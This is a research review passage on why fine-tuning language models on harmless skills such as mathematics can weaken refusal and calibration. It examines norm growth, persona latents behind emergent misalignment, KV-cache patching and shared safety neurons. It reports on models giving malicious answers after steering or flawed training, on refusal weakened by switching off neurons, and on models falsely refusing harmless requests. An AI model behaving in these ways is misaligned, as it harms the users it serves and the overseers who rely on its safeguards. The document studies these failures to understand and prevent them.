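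Researchers have also tested whether a model still carries information about its own accuracy. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) found a small set of "value neurons" whose activity predicts, before the answer begins, whether the model will get it right. Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's activations just before it answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On another question set, EntityQuestions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence. They then fine-tuned a base model from the same family on Qwen3-14B's responses, replacing its stated confidence with the probe's estimates. On question sets outside the training domain, the fine-tuned model's average ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for Qwen3-14B.

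This looks like overridden calibration, in which the model has a usable signal that its output doesn't reflect. But Xi and colleagues did not compare the reasoning model with an earlier version, so their result can't show that training caused the mismatch. The signal also mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, and its AUC was only 0.65 among responses to the same question. When applied to mathematics, the probe still ranked answers, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

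Damani and colleagues found much less of this signal in their RLVR model. A linear probe on its last layer had an AUC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on other datasets, close to chance. Xi and colleagues found the signal most stable in the middle layers, so the last layer may be a poor place to look. Transferring a middle-layer probe from the original model to the RLVR model, as Shi and colleagues did for honesty, would help show whether training erased the signal or only shifted its scale.

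## Checking whether the new skill's features have grown too large

A disposition can lose influence even when its internal signal is as strong as before. One possible explanation, the norm-growth hypothesis, is that training on a skill enlarges the skill's contribution to the residual stream, so normalisation leaves every other component with a smaller share.

In the earlier example, a refusal component of length 3 and a remainder of length 4 at right angles to it make a vector of length 5, so refusal's share is 3/5, or 0.60. Suppose training leaves both components unchanged on a harmful prompt but adds a skill component of length 12 at right angles to both. The vector's length becomes √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13, and refusal's share falls to 3/13, or about 0.23. Measuring the refusal component before normalisation would show no change, because its length is still 3.

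This can happen only if the skill component is present when the model reads a harmful prompt. A component that appears only in arithmetic problems can't dilute anything when the model reads a request for malware.

### The limit on dilution

The way a model computes its final scores limits how much dilution can explain. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the logits as the normalised stream after the last layer multiplied by an output matrix. Let h be that stream, and let w_R and w_C be the output vectors for a refusal token and a compliance token. With RMSNorm, and with its fixed weights absorbed into the output vectors, the gap between the two scores is

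(w_R − w_C) · h / rms(h).

A skill component that favours neither token leaves the numerator unchanged and multiplies the denominator by 13/5, or 2.6. All existing gaps between token scores shrink by that factor, so a gap of 4 becomes 1.54, but the highest-scoring token stays the same. If the refusal and compliance tokens were the only two, a model that samples would refuse 82% of the time instead of 98%, while one that always picks the top token would still refuse.

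Dilution at the last layer therefore acts like a higher sampling temperature. It can't explain the collapse that Guo and colleagues found after 100 harmless examples, because the average refusal margin in their tuned model was negative at the output. (The limit is less strict for LayerNorm, which often adds a fixed bias after normalising. The bias doesn't shrink, so it can tip a close choice.)

A large skill component can turn refusal into compliance if it also points partly towards compliance. Suppose the refusal component contributes 3 to the margin and everything else except the skill component contributes nothing. A skill component of length 12 that leans 17 degrees towards compliance from the perpendicular to the refusal direction contributes about −3.5, so the model complies. With the same lean and a length of 4, it contributes only about −1.2, and the model still refuses. Size matters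 here only because the skill and refusal directions are partly opposed.

Alternatively, earlier layers may respond nonlinearly to the smaller share. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer promotes refusal only when refusal's share of its input exceeds 0.4. If that share falls from 0.60 to 0.23, the neuron becomes inactive and later layers no longer receive its output. Attention can also amplify a change, because its weights depend exponentially on its scores. If the gap between the scores of two earlier tokens shrinks from 4 to 1.54, the ratio of their weights drops from 55 to about 5.

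### Growth with depth and during training

The residual stream normally gets longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream. If 100 outputs of length 1 are all at right angles, their sum has length 10, and another output at right angles to the rest turns it by only about 6 degrees. The stream grows faster when the outputs point in similar directions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports experiments in which standard models reached norms (lengths) up to 120 times those of a design meant to prevent this growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that counters the growth by rescaling the stream according to the number of outputs added so far.

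Later layers can then change the residual stream less. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's output with the stream it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. The layers' relative contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. A long residual stream vector in a late layer is therefore no sign of damage, so researchers have to compare the original and tuned models on the same prompts, layer by layer.

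Training can also make activation vectors longer without making the weights much larger. *PLoP* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2025) explains this by following the output of one weight matrix on a training input. Each update moves the output against the gradient, and early in training these moves tend to add up. In the paper's idealised linear network, the squared length of the output therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

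Hayou and colleagues also trained a three-layer linear network for 300 steps and found that most of the growth came in the first 200, when the loss also fell most. Random inputs of the same length produced no significant growth. They concluded that the growth came mainly from the weights aligning with their inputs, so a check of weight norms alone could miss the growth. But their network started from random weights, and an already trained model may not show the same early growth. Checkpoints from the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning would show whether it does.

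Weight norms rise during training on harmless skills. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined three versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained on code. One had continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python. The other two had been trained on 110,000 programming questions and answers, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. The norms of the attention and MLP matrices increased in all three.

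Gupta, Fang and colleagues don't consider this growth harmful, and they suggest this is because all the matrices grow together. The example above supports their reasoning, since doubling every component from 3, 4 and 12 to 6, 8 and 24 leaves refusal's share at 0.23. But they didn't test whether the code training changed refusal, honesty or calibration.

Some increase is also what one would expect whatever the model learns. If training changes a matrix W by Δ, then

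‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖².

A change unrelated to the existing weights is nearly orthogonal to them, so adding it increases the weight norm. A larger norm is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a disposition such as refusal.

### Outsized layers after knowledge editing

The clearest evidence that growth can damage a model comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts by rewriting a few weight matrices. A typical editing method first finds an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes one or more matrices to produce that vector for the edited fact, while altering their other outputs as little as possible.

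*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) tested 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, made 100 at a time in the MLP blocks of layers 4 to 8. The norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with one editing method, MEMIT, and doubled with another, AlphaEdit. The paper also adds up the lengths of the vectors that all the attention and MLP blocks wrote to the residual stream. Layer 8's MLP block accounted for 1% of this total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the edited layers together accounted for 85%.

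Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues call this importance hacking. The edits succeed partly because the edited layers' output outweighs that of the other layers, which also reduces the model's general abilities. The 85% figure is less precise than it looks, because it is calculated by adding the vectors' lengths without accounting for their directions. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the edited layers' share of the final stream could be larger or smaller.

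The norm of the residual stream can even fall. Gupta, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to layer 17 of GPT2-XL with an editor called ROME. By layer 40, the norm was about half its original value. The stream's direction had also changed. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's layers apart began to mislabel them after the edits. A check for dominance should therefore measure each component's share of the stream, since the total norm can fall while one component comes to dominate.

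Dominance is probably more likely in knowledge editing than in skill training, because editing rewrites a few matrices thousands of times and leaves the rest of the model frozen, whereas skill training usually updates most layers together. LoRA applied to only a few layers would be closer to knowledge editing.

### Separating length from direction

To prevent the damage, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the edited matrix and the original. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised the overall editing score from 50.1 to 71.9, and the model kept its general abilities for longer. The penalty helped much less with AlphaEdit. Because it limits every kind of change to the matrix, the improvement doesn't show that the matrix's norm was the problem.

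Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, isolate length better. They argue that growth feeds on itself, because a larger matrix leads the editor to choose longer output vectors, and writing these enlarges the matrix again. Their method rescales each new vector to a typical length from the unedited model and keeps its direction. If v̂ is the vector the editor chose and τ is the reference length, the method writes

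v = τ v̂ / ‖v̂‖.

Rescaling raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%, which is good evidence that excess length caused much of the failure. But length may not explain the whole gain, because the editor computes each edit from weights changed by the previous one, so rescaling also changes the directions of later edits. Rescaling didn't prevent all the side effects either. After a long series of edits, Llama-3-8B scored 60.4 on a test of whether neighbouring facts stay intact, compared with 89.8 before editing.

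In ordinary fine-tuning, the size of the weights seems to matter far less. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is an output direction and the singular value σᵢ scales the term's output. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) restored the original singular values after training and kept the new directions. Performance barely changed, on the trained task or outside it. Training had altered the values by no more than 0.005, so there was little to restore. This is evidence against growth in the weights, but activations could still have grown through the alignment that Hayou and colleagues describe.

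Restoring directions has a larger effect. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) reports experiments that kept the original singular values and restored only some of the original singular vectors. Restoring the vectors with the largest singular values consistently reduced forgetting, but sometimes erased almost all of the new skill. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes protecting these same directions during training.

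Two studies disagree about whether forgetting comes from one dominant direction in the weight update. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B and then removed the top singular direction of each weight update. This direction accounted for only about 15% of the update's squared norm, yet without it the model recalled old facts almost as well as before training. Removing a random direction didn't help. Removing the top direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so it carried part of what the model had learned.

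*A Deafening Silence* (2026) found the reverse for output embeddings, the vectors that turn the stream into token scores. Removing the dominant direction of their change left forgetting at 0.98 to 1.10 times its previous level, though it harmed the new learning. Keeping only that direction made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. The dominant direction may therefore matter for forgetting in some parts of a model and not in others. Both studies measured knowledge or text prediction, so neither shows what happens to refusal.

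Gradient starvation is an older idea about dominant features. Once one feature makes the right answer almost certain, the gradient is tiny, and other useful features receive almost no further training. This explains why a network may never learn a weaker feature, but not why refusal would fade in a model that has already learned it. Mathematics data contain no harmful requests, so they would do nothing to maintain refusal even if no feature were dominant.

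A model trained on mathematics would allow a more direct test of the norm-growth hypothesis. Researchers would find the refusal direction in the original model, then run the tuned model on harmful prompts and measure the residual stream's component along that direction, both in absolute terms and as a share of the stream's total length. If the component is unchanged but its share has fallen, dilution is possible. They would then add a random vector to the original model's stream, at right angles to the refusal direction and as long as the component that training added. If the original model complies as often as the tuned one and its answers remain coherent, added length alone is enough to weaken refusal. If the component from training has this effect but the random vector does not, the component's direction matters.

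Multiplying the whole residual stream by a constant would be a poor substitute, because the next normalisation removes the constant. The only lasting effect is that the outputs of later layers are smaller relative to the stream.

### Finding the features that grew or shrank

Norms can show that something in the stream has grown, but not what it represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps to identify it. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of possible features, called latents, using only a few at a time. Each latent has its own direction in the stream. To compare two models, researchers run the same prompts through both and calculate, for each latent k,

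Δₖ = (average activation in the tuned model) − (average activation in the original).

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes candidates from both ends of this ranking, the latents that rose most and those that fell most. Under the norm-growth hypothesis, latents for the skill should rise on harmful prompts. Latents for refusal could stay the same, because dilution reduces their share without lowering their activation.

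In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice or insecure code. Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and covered the model's middle layer. They took the 1,000 latents whose activations rose most and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the residual stream. Ten of these latents had the strongest control over misaligned answers.

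The most influential latent was latent 10, the "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. An SAE comparison might therefore reveal a change before behavioural tests do.

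*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger causal evidence in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers found a small set of persona directions in the model before fine-tuning. Removing these from the activations throughout training on flawed data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradients made almost no difference, which also suggests that checking the weights can miss what matters in the activations.

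Training can also weaken useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many were related to answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most is active on explanatory text and strongest on the token that opens each assistant message. Restoring it by steering brought misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But weakening such latents in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so losing them alone is probably not enough.

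All these results come from flawed data, and the toxic persona doesn't seem to play the same role after harmless skill training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written mathematics and code, and latent 10 was not very active afterwards. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but mostly when their text had also become incoherent. Fewer than 1% of answers from coherent checkpoints were misaligned. Misalignment and incoherence both decreased when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the training answers in its own words. Similarly, Fraser and colleagues' model became much less harmful when trained on its own answers.

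These tests measured malicious answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model could pass them and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Harmless data can also worsen an existing problem. A version of GPT-4o without refusal training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning on harmless human-written data and up to three times as often afterward, mainly in the areas where it was already misaligned.

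The weakened assistant features may be more relevant to skill training. OpenAI speculates that teaching a model any new persona suppresses its default one. If so, a model that has learned only to solve equations might also behave less like an assistant, but this is untested. To test it, researchers could run the same comparison on a mathematics model, using harmful prompts and a control trained on similar text that doesn't teach the skill.

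Repetitive answers may also make the new skill's features dominate, even when the data isn't flawed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, studied the reverse problem, in which training on refusals makes a model decline harmless requests. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each. As the share of safety examples rose from 0% to 40%, false refusals rose from 63% to 84%, and variation in the residual stream became concentrated in fewer directions.

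The correlation is weak evidence that this concentration causes false refusals, because more refusal examples would teach a model to refuse more anyway. But a training penalty on the concentration cut false refusals by over 35 points, which suggests that the concentration contributed. Worked solutions in mathematics also follow set patterns and could produce a similar concentration.

Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers about recovery. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally fast recovery at first, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Changes in gradient norms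 didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Mathematics solutions are usually much longer than refusals, so a comparison of features before and after training needs a control with answers of similar length.

### Behaviour attached to template tokens

The norm-growth hypothesis does not yet explain why a skill's features would be active on a harmful prompt. They may be active because training attaches new behaviour to tokens that all prompts share. Chat models use a template with fixed tokens that mark the system prompt, the user's turn and the start of the reply. If these tokens are the same in every training example, a change in how the model processes them will also affect prompts on other subjects.

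*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tests where fine-tuned behaviour lies in a model. As a model reads a prompt, its attention heads store a key and a value for each token in the KV cache, which they use when processing later tokens. Loos and Eberle copied the cache from a tuned model into the original, and vice versa. If the tuned model's cache changes how the original behaves, the fine-tuned change lies in how the tuned model processed the earlier tokens; if it has no effect, the change lies mainly in how the model generates the answer.

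They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks with LoRA. Copying a tuned model's cache into the original model transferred most response habits, including refusing harmless requests, and much of the misalignment learned from bad advice. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The original model never gave such answers by itself, but did so 4.8% of the time with the tuned model's cache. Harmless skills, such as extracting records or converting spelling to pronunciation, mostly didn't transfer.

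When Loos and Eberle copied the cache one token at a time, most of the effect came from a few positions, particularly in the system prompt and the template. The last token before the reply had a large effect on misalignment and sycophancy. All these tokens were the same in every training example, as the shared-token hypothesis predicts. The pattern weakened with higher learning rates or when training updated all the weights, so it may not apply to the harsher training that Guo and colleagues used.

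*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a behaviour spreads beyond the system prompt used in training. The researchers trained 120 models on four behaviours, each under 15 system prompts. Two of the behaviours, mentioning goblins and reasoning more briefly about mathematics, involved no bad advice or cheating. Before training, the researchers measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behaviours learned under prompts close to the default tended to spread more widely. The average correlation between this distance and how confined the behaviour stayed was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

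They then studied two behaviours, goblin mentions and cheating on coding tests, by replacing activations in the tuned models with those of the original. Behaviours that spread widely depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, while confined ones depended more on the system prompt. The pattern also held for goblin mentions, so it doesn't seem to require flawed data.

An experiment that moved one system prompt closer to the default gave less decisive support. The researchers first trained the model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the first step, and the measure of how confined it stayed fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. But different preliminary training that barely changed the prompt's distance from the default also lowered the measure, to 16.9. Part of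 the effect may therefore come from extra training of any kind.

These studies suggest how harmless skill training could weaken refusal, but they don't show that it does. Loos and Eberle measured whether skills transferred through the cache, but didn't check whether the same training had reduced refusal. To find out, researchers could give a model trained on mathematics the original model's cache for harmful prompts and let it write the replies. If it refuses again, and still solves mathematics problems with the original cache, the loss of refusal lies in how it processes the prompt, while the skill lies mainly in how it generates text. Copying the cache only at the template tokens would then show whether the loss occurs at those tokens. Researchers should also test harmless requests, in case the original cache makes the model refuse everything.

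## Finding neurons and directions that the skill and refusal share

Learning a skill could also weaken refusal if both rely on the same neurons, or if their directions in the residual stream partly oppose each other. Yan and colleagues looked for shared neurons. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for opposed directions and tried to protect refusal by restricting movement along one of them. Both groups trained models on harmless reasoning data, and several models in each study still refused about as often as before.

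### Which data weakened refusal

Yan and colleagues compared ordinary GSM8K training with their copying task, in which a model might only have to repeat what Natalia sold to her friends. They also compared the two rewritten sets of worked solutions, one with mental shortcuts and one without. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful responses to HEx-PHI. The last four models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token.

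| Model | GSM8K | Copying task | Shortcuts removed | Shortcuts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | 22.17 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | 21.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.28 | 7.16 | 0.30 | 7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.29 | −4.77 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | 21.07 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | −0.65 | 5.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.64 | 13.31 | 29.20 | 36.00 |
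| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | 4.63 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different changes after GSM8K for two models, 14.18 for Mixtral and 0.67 for Phi-3.5-MoE.)

The average change after the copying task was negligible, but the two Mistral models showed large rises, so most of their loss of refusal didn't depend on learning to reason. However, all eight models gave more harmful responses after GSM8K than after copying, by 3.3 to 10.9 points. This consistency is the study's best evidence that reasoning data have an effect of their own. Answer length could explain part of the difference. The copying answers are single short sentences, so a model trained on them may write shorter replies, with less room for harmful detail.

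Yan and colleagues also trained on MATH401, a set of bare calculations, and MATH500. Harmful responses rose by just under one point on average after each, compared with about five after GSM8K. They attribute the difference to task difficulty, but GSM8K problems are at elementary-school level, while MATH500 includes precalculus. Training on GSM8K also took about 690 weight updates, compared with roughly 90 for MATH401 and 110 for MATH500, so the amount of training could explain the pattern just as well.

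The shortcuts had a larger effect than the mathematics. They included easy confirmation of a first guess, reliance on familiar patterns and following instructions only in part. Adding them raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 14.9 points. With shortcuts removed, the average rise was 1.8 points, all of it due to Mixtral, and the rate fell in five of the eight models. To check whether sentence complexity, formality, word length or answer length could explain the gap, Yan and colleagues retrained on subsets that scored high or low on each. The gap stayed between 21 and 29 points.

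This counts against the idea that reasoning and refusal compete for neurons. Careful solutions also teach mathematics, so if the two competed, most of the models trained on careful solutions should have shown weaker refusal. This argument assumes that both versions taught equally well, which a mathematics test of both sets of models could confirm. The editing prompt also supports the earlier objection that the shortcut data are flawed. It specified a "misbehavior style" for the rewriting model, GPT-4o-mini, and its examples included overconfidence and after-the-fact rationalisation.

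Which model seems most vulnerable depends on the test. On HEx-PHI, GSM8K training hurt Mistral-7B most among the four ordinary models, followed by Qwen3-4B, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo2-1B. On HarmBench's 200 requests, the order was Phi-3.5-Mini (10.61 points), OLMo2-1B (6.03), Mistral-7B (2.98) and Qwen3-4B (2.91). The effect also occurs outside mathematics. Training on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, raised harmful responses in these models by an average of 5.81 points on HEx-PHI and 10.27 on HarmBench.

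### Switching off refusal neurons

To find neurons involved in refusal, Yan and colleagues made a second version of each HEx-PHI request by adding a sentence in which the user states a harmful purpose, such as money laundering. Models refuse these versions more often. In Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful responses fell from 22.94% to 5%.

The researchers had the model answer both versions and recorded each MLP neuron's highest activation over the request and the answer. For each pair, they listed the neurons whose activation rose most in the explicit version, then kept only those that appeared on every list. Finally, they set these neurons' activations to zero while the model answered new prompts.

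When Yan and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified, harmful responses rose by an average of 13.26 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18.19 points. When they switched off the same number of random neurons, harmful responses fell by 2.19 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 7.32 points. They conclude that refusal and mathematics depend on many of the same neurons.

General damage to the model could produce the same result. The search favours neurons with large activations, and zeroing a large activation disturbs a model more than zeroing a typical one. Random neurons with equally large activations would be a fairer control. The two versions of each request also differ in wording, so some of the neurons may respond to mentions of crime rather than contribute to refusal.

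A stricter search comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, who studied ten models that accept both images and text. They point out that a zero may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so the damage may have nothing to do with safety. Instead of zero, they gave each candidate neuron its average activation on harmless requests, as if the request had looked safe. They then measured the drop in the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, and compared it with the drops for 300 control neurons:

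Z = (average drop for the neuron − average drop for controls) / (standard deviation for controls).

Neurons passed if their Z was high enough after a correction for testing many candidates. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, the researchers ran the search three times, each time switching off the neurons they had already found. They found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model. Switching these off lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used in the search, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Refusal can therefore depend on neurons that matter little for general knowledge. MMLU requires less multi-step reasoning than mathematics problems do, so testing the same neurons on GSM8K would check Yan and colleagues' claim more directly.

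*Perturbation Probing* (2026) got a different result with Qwen3-4B, one of the models Yan and colleagues used. Switching off its 50 highest-ranked safety neurons changed the wording of its refusals but produced no harmful content. The neuron that mattered most for safety in general was also not among the 500 that mattered most on prompts about suicide. Lists of safety neurons evidently depend on the search method and the prompts, so an overlap between one list and a list of mathematics neurons may not generalise.

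A count of shared neurons supports the sharing hypothesis only if it clearly exceeds the overlap expected by chance. *NeuronTune* (2025) reports 64 to 104 neurons that belong to both its safety set and its general-ability set, with more overlap as either set grows. If two sets of s and t neurons are picked independently at random from N, their expected overlap is st/N. For example, two random sets of 1,000 neurons out of 100,000 would share about 10, and two sets of 3,000 would share about 90.

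In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, disabling reasoning to see what happens to refusal. They trained a probe on each attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct to tell right answers from wrong ones, then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose probes were most accurate. Probes for correct reasoning fell to about 50% accuracy, or chance, throughout the models, while probes for safety stayed near 100%. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusal hardly depends on reasoning. But the reasoning probes in those 11 layers had been close to chance from the start, so noise may have determined which heads they disabled.

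*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) found that disabling reasoning made two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, safer. The study scored each weight W by |W| × ‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the strength of the input that reaches it, once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. The researchers then removed components in the top 40% for reasoning, except those also in the top 30% for safety. The models gave clearly fewer harmful answers on two benchmarks, but removing a random 20% of components made no difference.

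Li, Si and colleagues conclude that reasoning masks a safety mechanism that still exists. Their method spares the components most important to safety, so the result points to one set of neurons suppressing another rather than to shared neurons. However, removing reasoning components could leave a model too impaired to write a useful harmful answer, which would look like safety unless someone counted explicit refusals. The researchers also note that the R1-distilled models don't descend from aligned ones, so the refusals that appeared may not be behavior the models had lost in training.

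### The Reciprocal Activation Shift

Yan and colleagues wanted a number that would track the conflict during training. For a group of n neurons, let aⱼ be the activation of neuron j in the original model and bⱼ its activation in the tuned model. Over the neurons whose activation on harmful requests fell, they calculate

δ_safe = (1/n) Σ |(aⱼ − bⱼ) / bⱼ × aⱼ|,

and over those whose activation on mathematics rose,

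δ_math = (1/n) Σ |(bⱼ − aⱼ) / aⱼ × bⱼ|.

The Reciprocal Activation Shift (RAS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

RAS = 2 δ_safe δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math).

RAS is the harmonic mean of two shifts, so it is high only if both shifts are large. Shifts of 2 and 2 give an RAS of 2, but shifts of 0.1 and 3.9 give about 0.2. In the four ordinary models, RAS was higher after training on solutions with shortcuts than on solutions without them.

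RAS can be high even if no single neuron both loses activation on harmful requests and gains it on mathematics, because half the group could do the first and the other half the second. The formula is also sensitive to small activations. A neuron that falls from 1 to 0.5 on harmful requests adds 1 to the sum for δ_safe, while one that falls from 1 to 0.01 adds 99, so a few neurons with near-zero activations can determine the result.

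The researchers saved eight checkpoints during GSM8K training and correlated RAS with the change in harmful responses. The table compares RAS with three alternatives. KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities on the training task have moved from the original model's.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
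| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| δ_math alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

RAS had the highest average, but δ_math alone, which contains no information about safety, did better in OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B. After training on the logic puzzles, the averages were almost the same, 0.58 for RAS and 0.56 for δ_math.

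Eight checkpoints is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, a correlation would need to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and checkpoints from a single run are not independent. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, so the number of training steps would be a useful baseline. In OLMo2-1B, harmful responses rose by only 0.29 points by the end of training, so the correlation of 0.71 may mostly reflect noise.

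Yan and colleagues write that RAS predicts the loss of refusal, but they calculate it from checkpoints whose refusal has already changed. It can therefore be used to monitor the loss, but not to forecast it before training. Even for monitoring, it saves little work, because it requires the model to answer harmful requests, and a judge could score those answers directly. A fairer test would be to calculate RAS early in training and use it to predict the final loss of refusal in models that weren't used to choose the formula.

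### Opposed directions for reasoning and refusal

If the skill and refusal use the same neurons, switching some off to protect refusal also harms the skill. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked at directions, which can differ even when the neurons are the same. They used LoRA to train the instruction-tuned 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, with solutions that included a long thinking passage before the answer. Of each model's 300 answers on HEx-PHI, the harmful share rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

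They count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment if safety gets worse while reasoning stays level or improves. Both models met this criterion, but neither clearly gained skill, so it is hard to establish that a new skill competed with safety. Accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, went from 29.7% to 28.6% in the smaller model and from 33.3% to 35.7% in the larger. Changes on the 2024 and 2025 AIME math competitions were mixed and mostly within the variation between runs.

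To find a safety direction, the researchers paired each of 520 harmful requests with one fixed refusal and one compliant answer. They ran both conversations through the original model and subtracted the average activation for compliance from the average for refusal. They found the reasoning direction similarly, by taking the difference between average activations for correct and incorrect solutions to four sets of problems.

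They then compared the directions R and S at each layer with a whitened cosine:

cos_w(R, S) = RᵀΣ⁻¹S / √((RᵀΣ⁻¹R)(SᵀΣ⁻¹S)).

Here Σ describes how activations vary across 600 prompts, and dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which they vary widely. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. It averaged about −0.13 in the layers the researchers later targeted. Moving activations towards correct reasoning would therefore also move them slightly away from refusal.

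This value is less reliable than its consistent sign suggests. The activations have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger, but 600 prompts can show variation in at most 599 directions. For the remaining directions, the method substitutes a variance of 0.001, which becomes a weight of 1,000 when Σ is inverted, so directions in which the prompts never varied can dominate the result. Neighbouring layers also share most of the residual stream, so negative values in many consecutive layers aren't independent evidence. Repeating the calculation with many more prompts, and comparing the result with random directions, would show how unusual −0.13 is.

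The directions may not cleanly represent the skill and refusal. Zhu and colleagues describe the correct solutions as reference answers and the incorrect ones as the model's own, so the direction between them would also reflect who wrote the solution. However, their sample counts suggest that they may have used the model's own correct answers instead, since the 133 correct GPQA solutions for the 3B model match the number it solved. The safety direction comes from a single refusal text. Joad and colleagues found that the direction for refusing harmful requests has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusing harmless ones, so a direction from one kind of refusal may miss much of the rest.

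To locate the damage, Zhu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure from the study of invented tools. For each layer, they calculated

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts),

comparing the original and tuned models. A value above 1 means that training changed the layer's response to harmful prompts more than its response to harmless ones. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and at 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model.

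They then measured how far training had moved the activations on harmful prompts along the safety direction:

d = (h_tuned − h_original) · S.

In the 7B model, d averaged −7.08 in the peak layers, a clear move away from refusal. In the 3B model it averaged −0.013, because positive and negative shifts in different layers cancelled out. Refusal weakened by a similar amount in both models, so the idea that reasoning training pushes activations away from refusal fits only the 7B model well.

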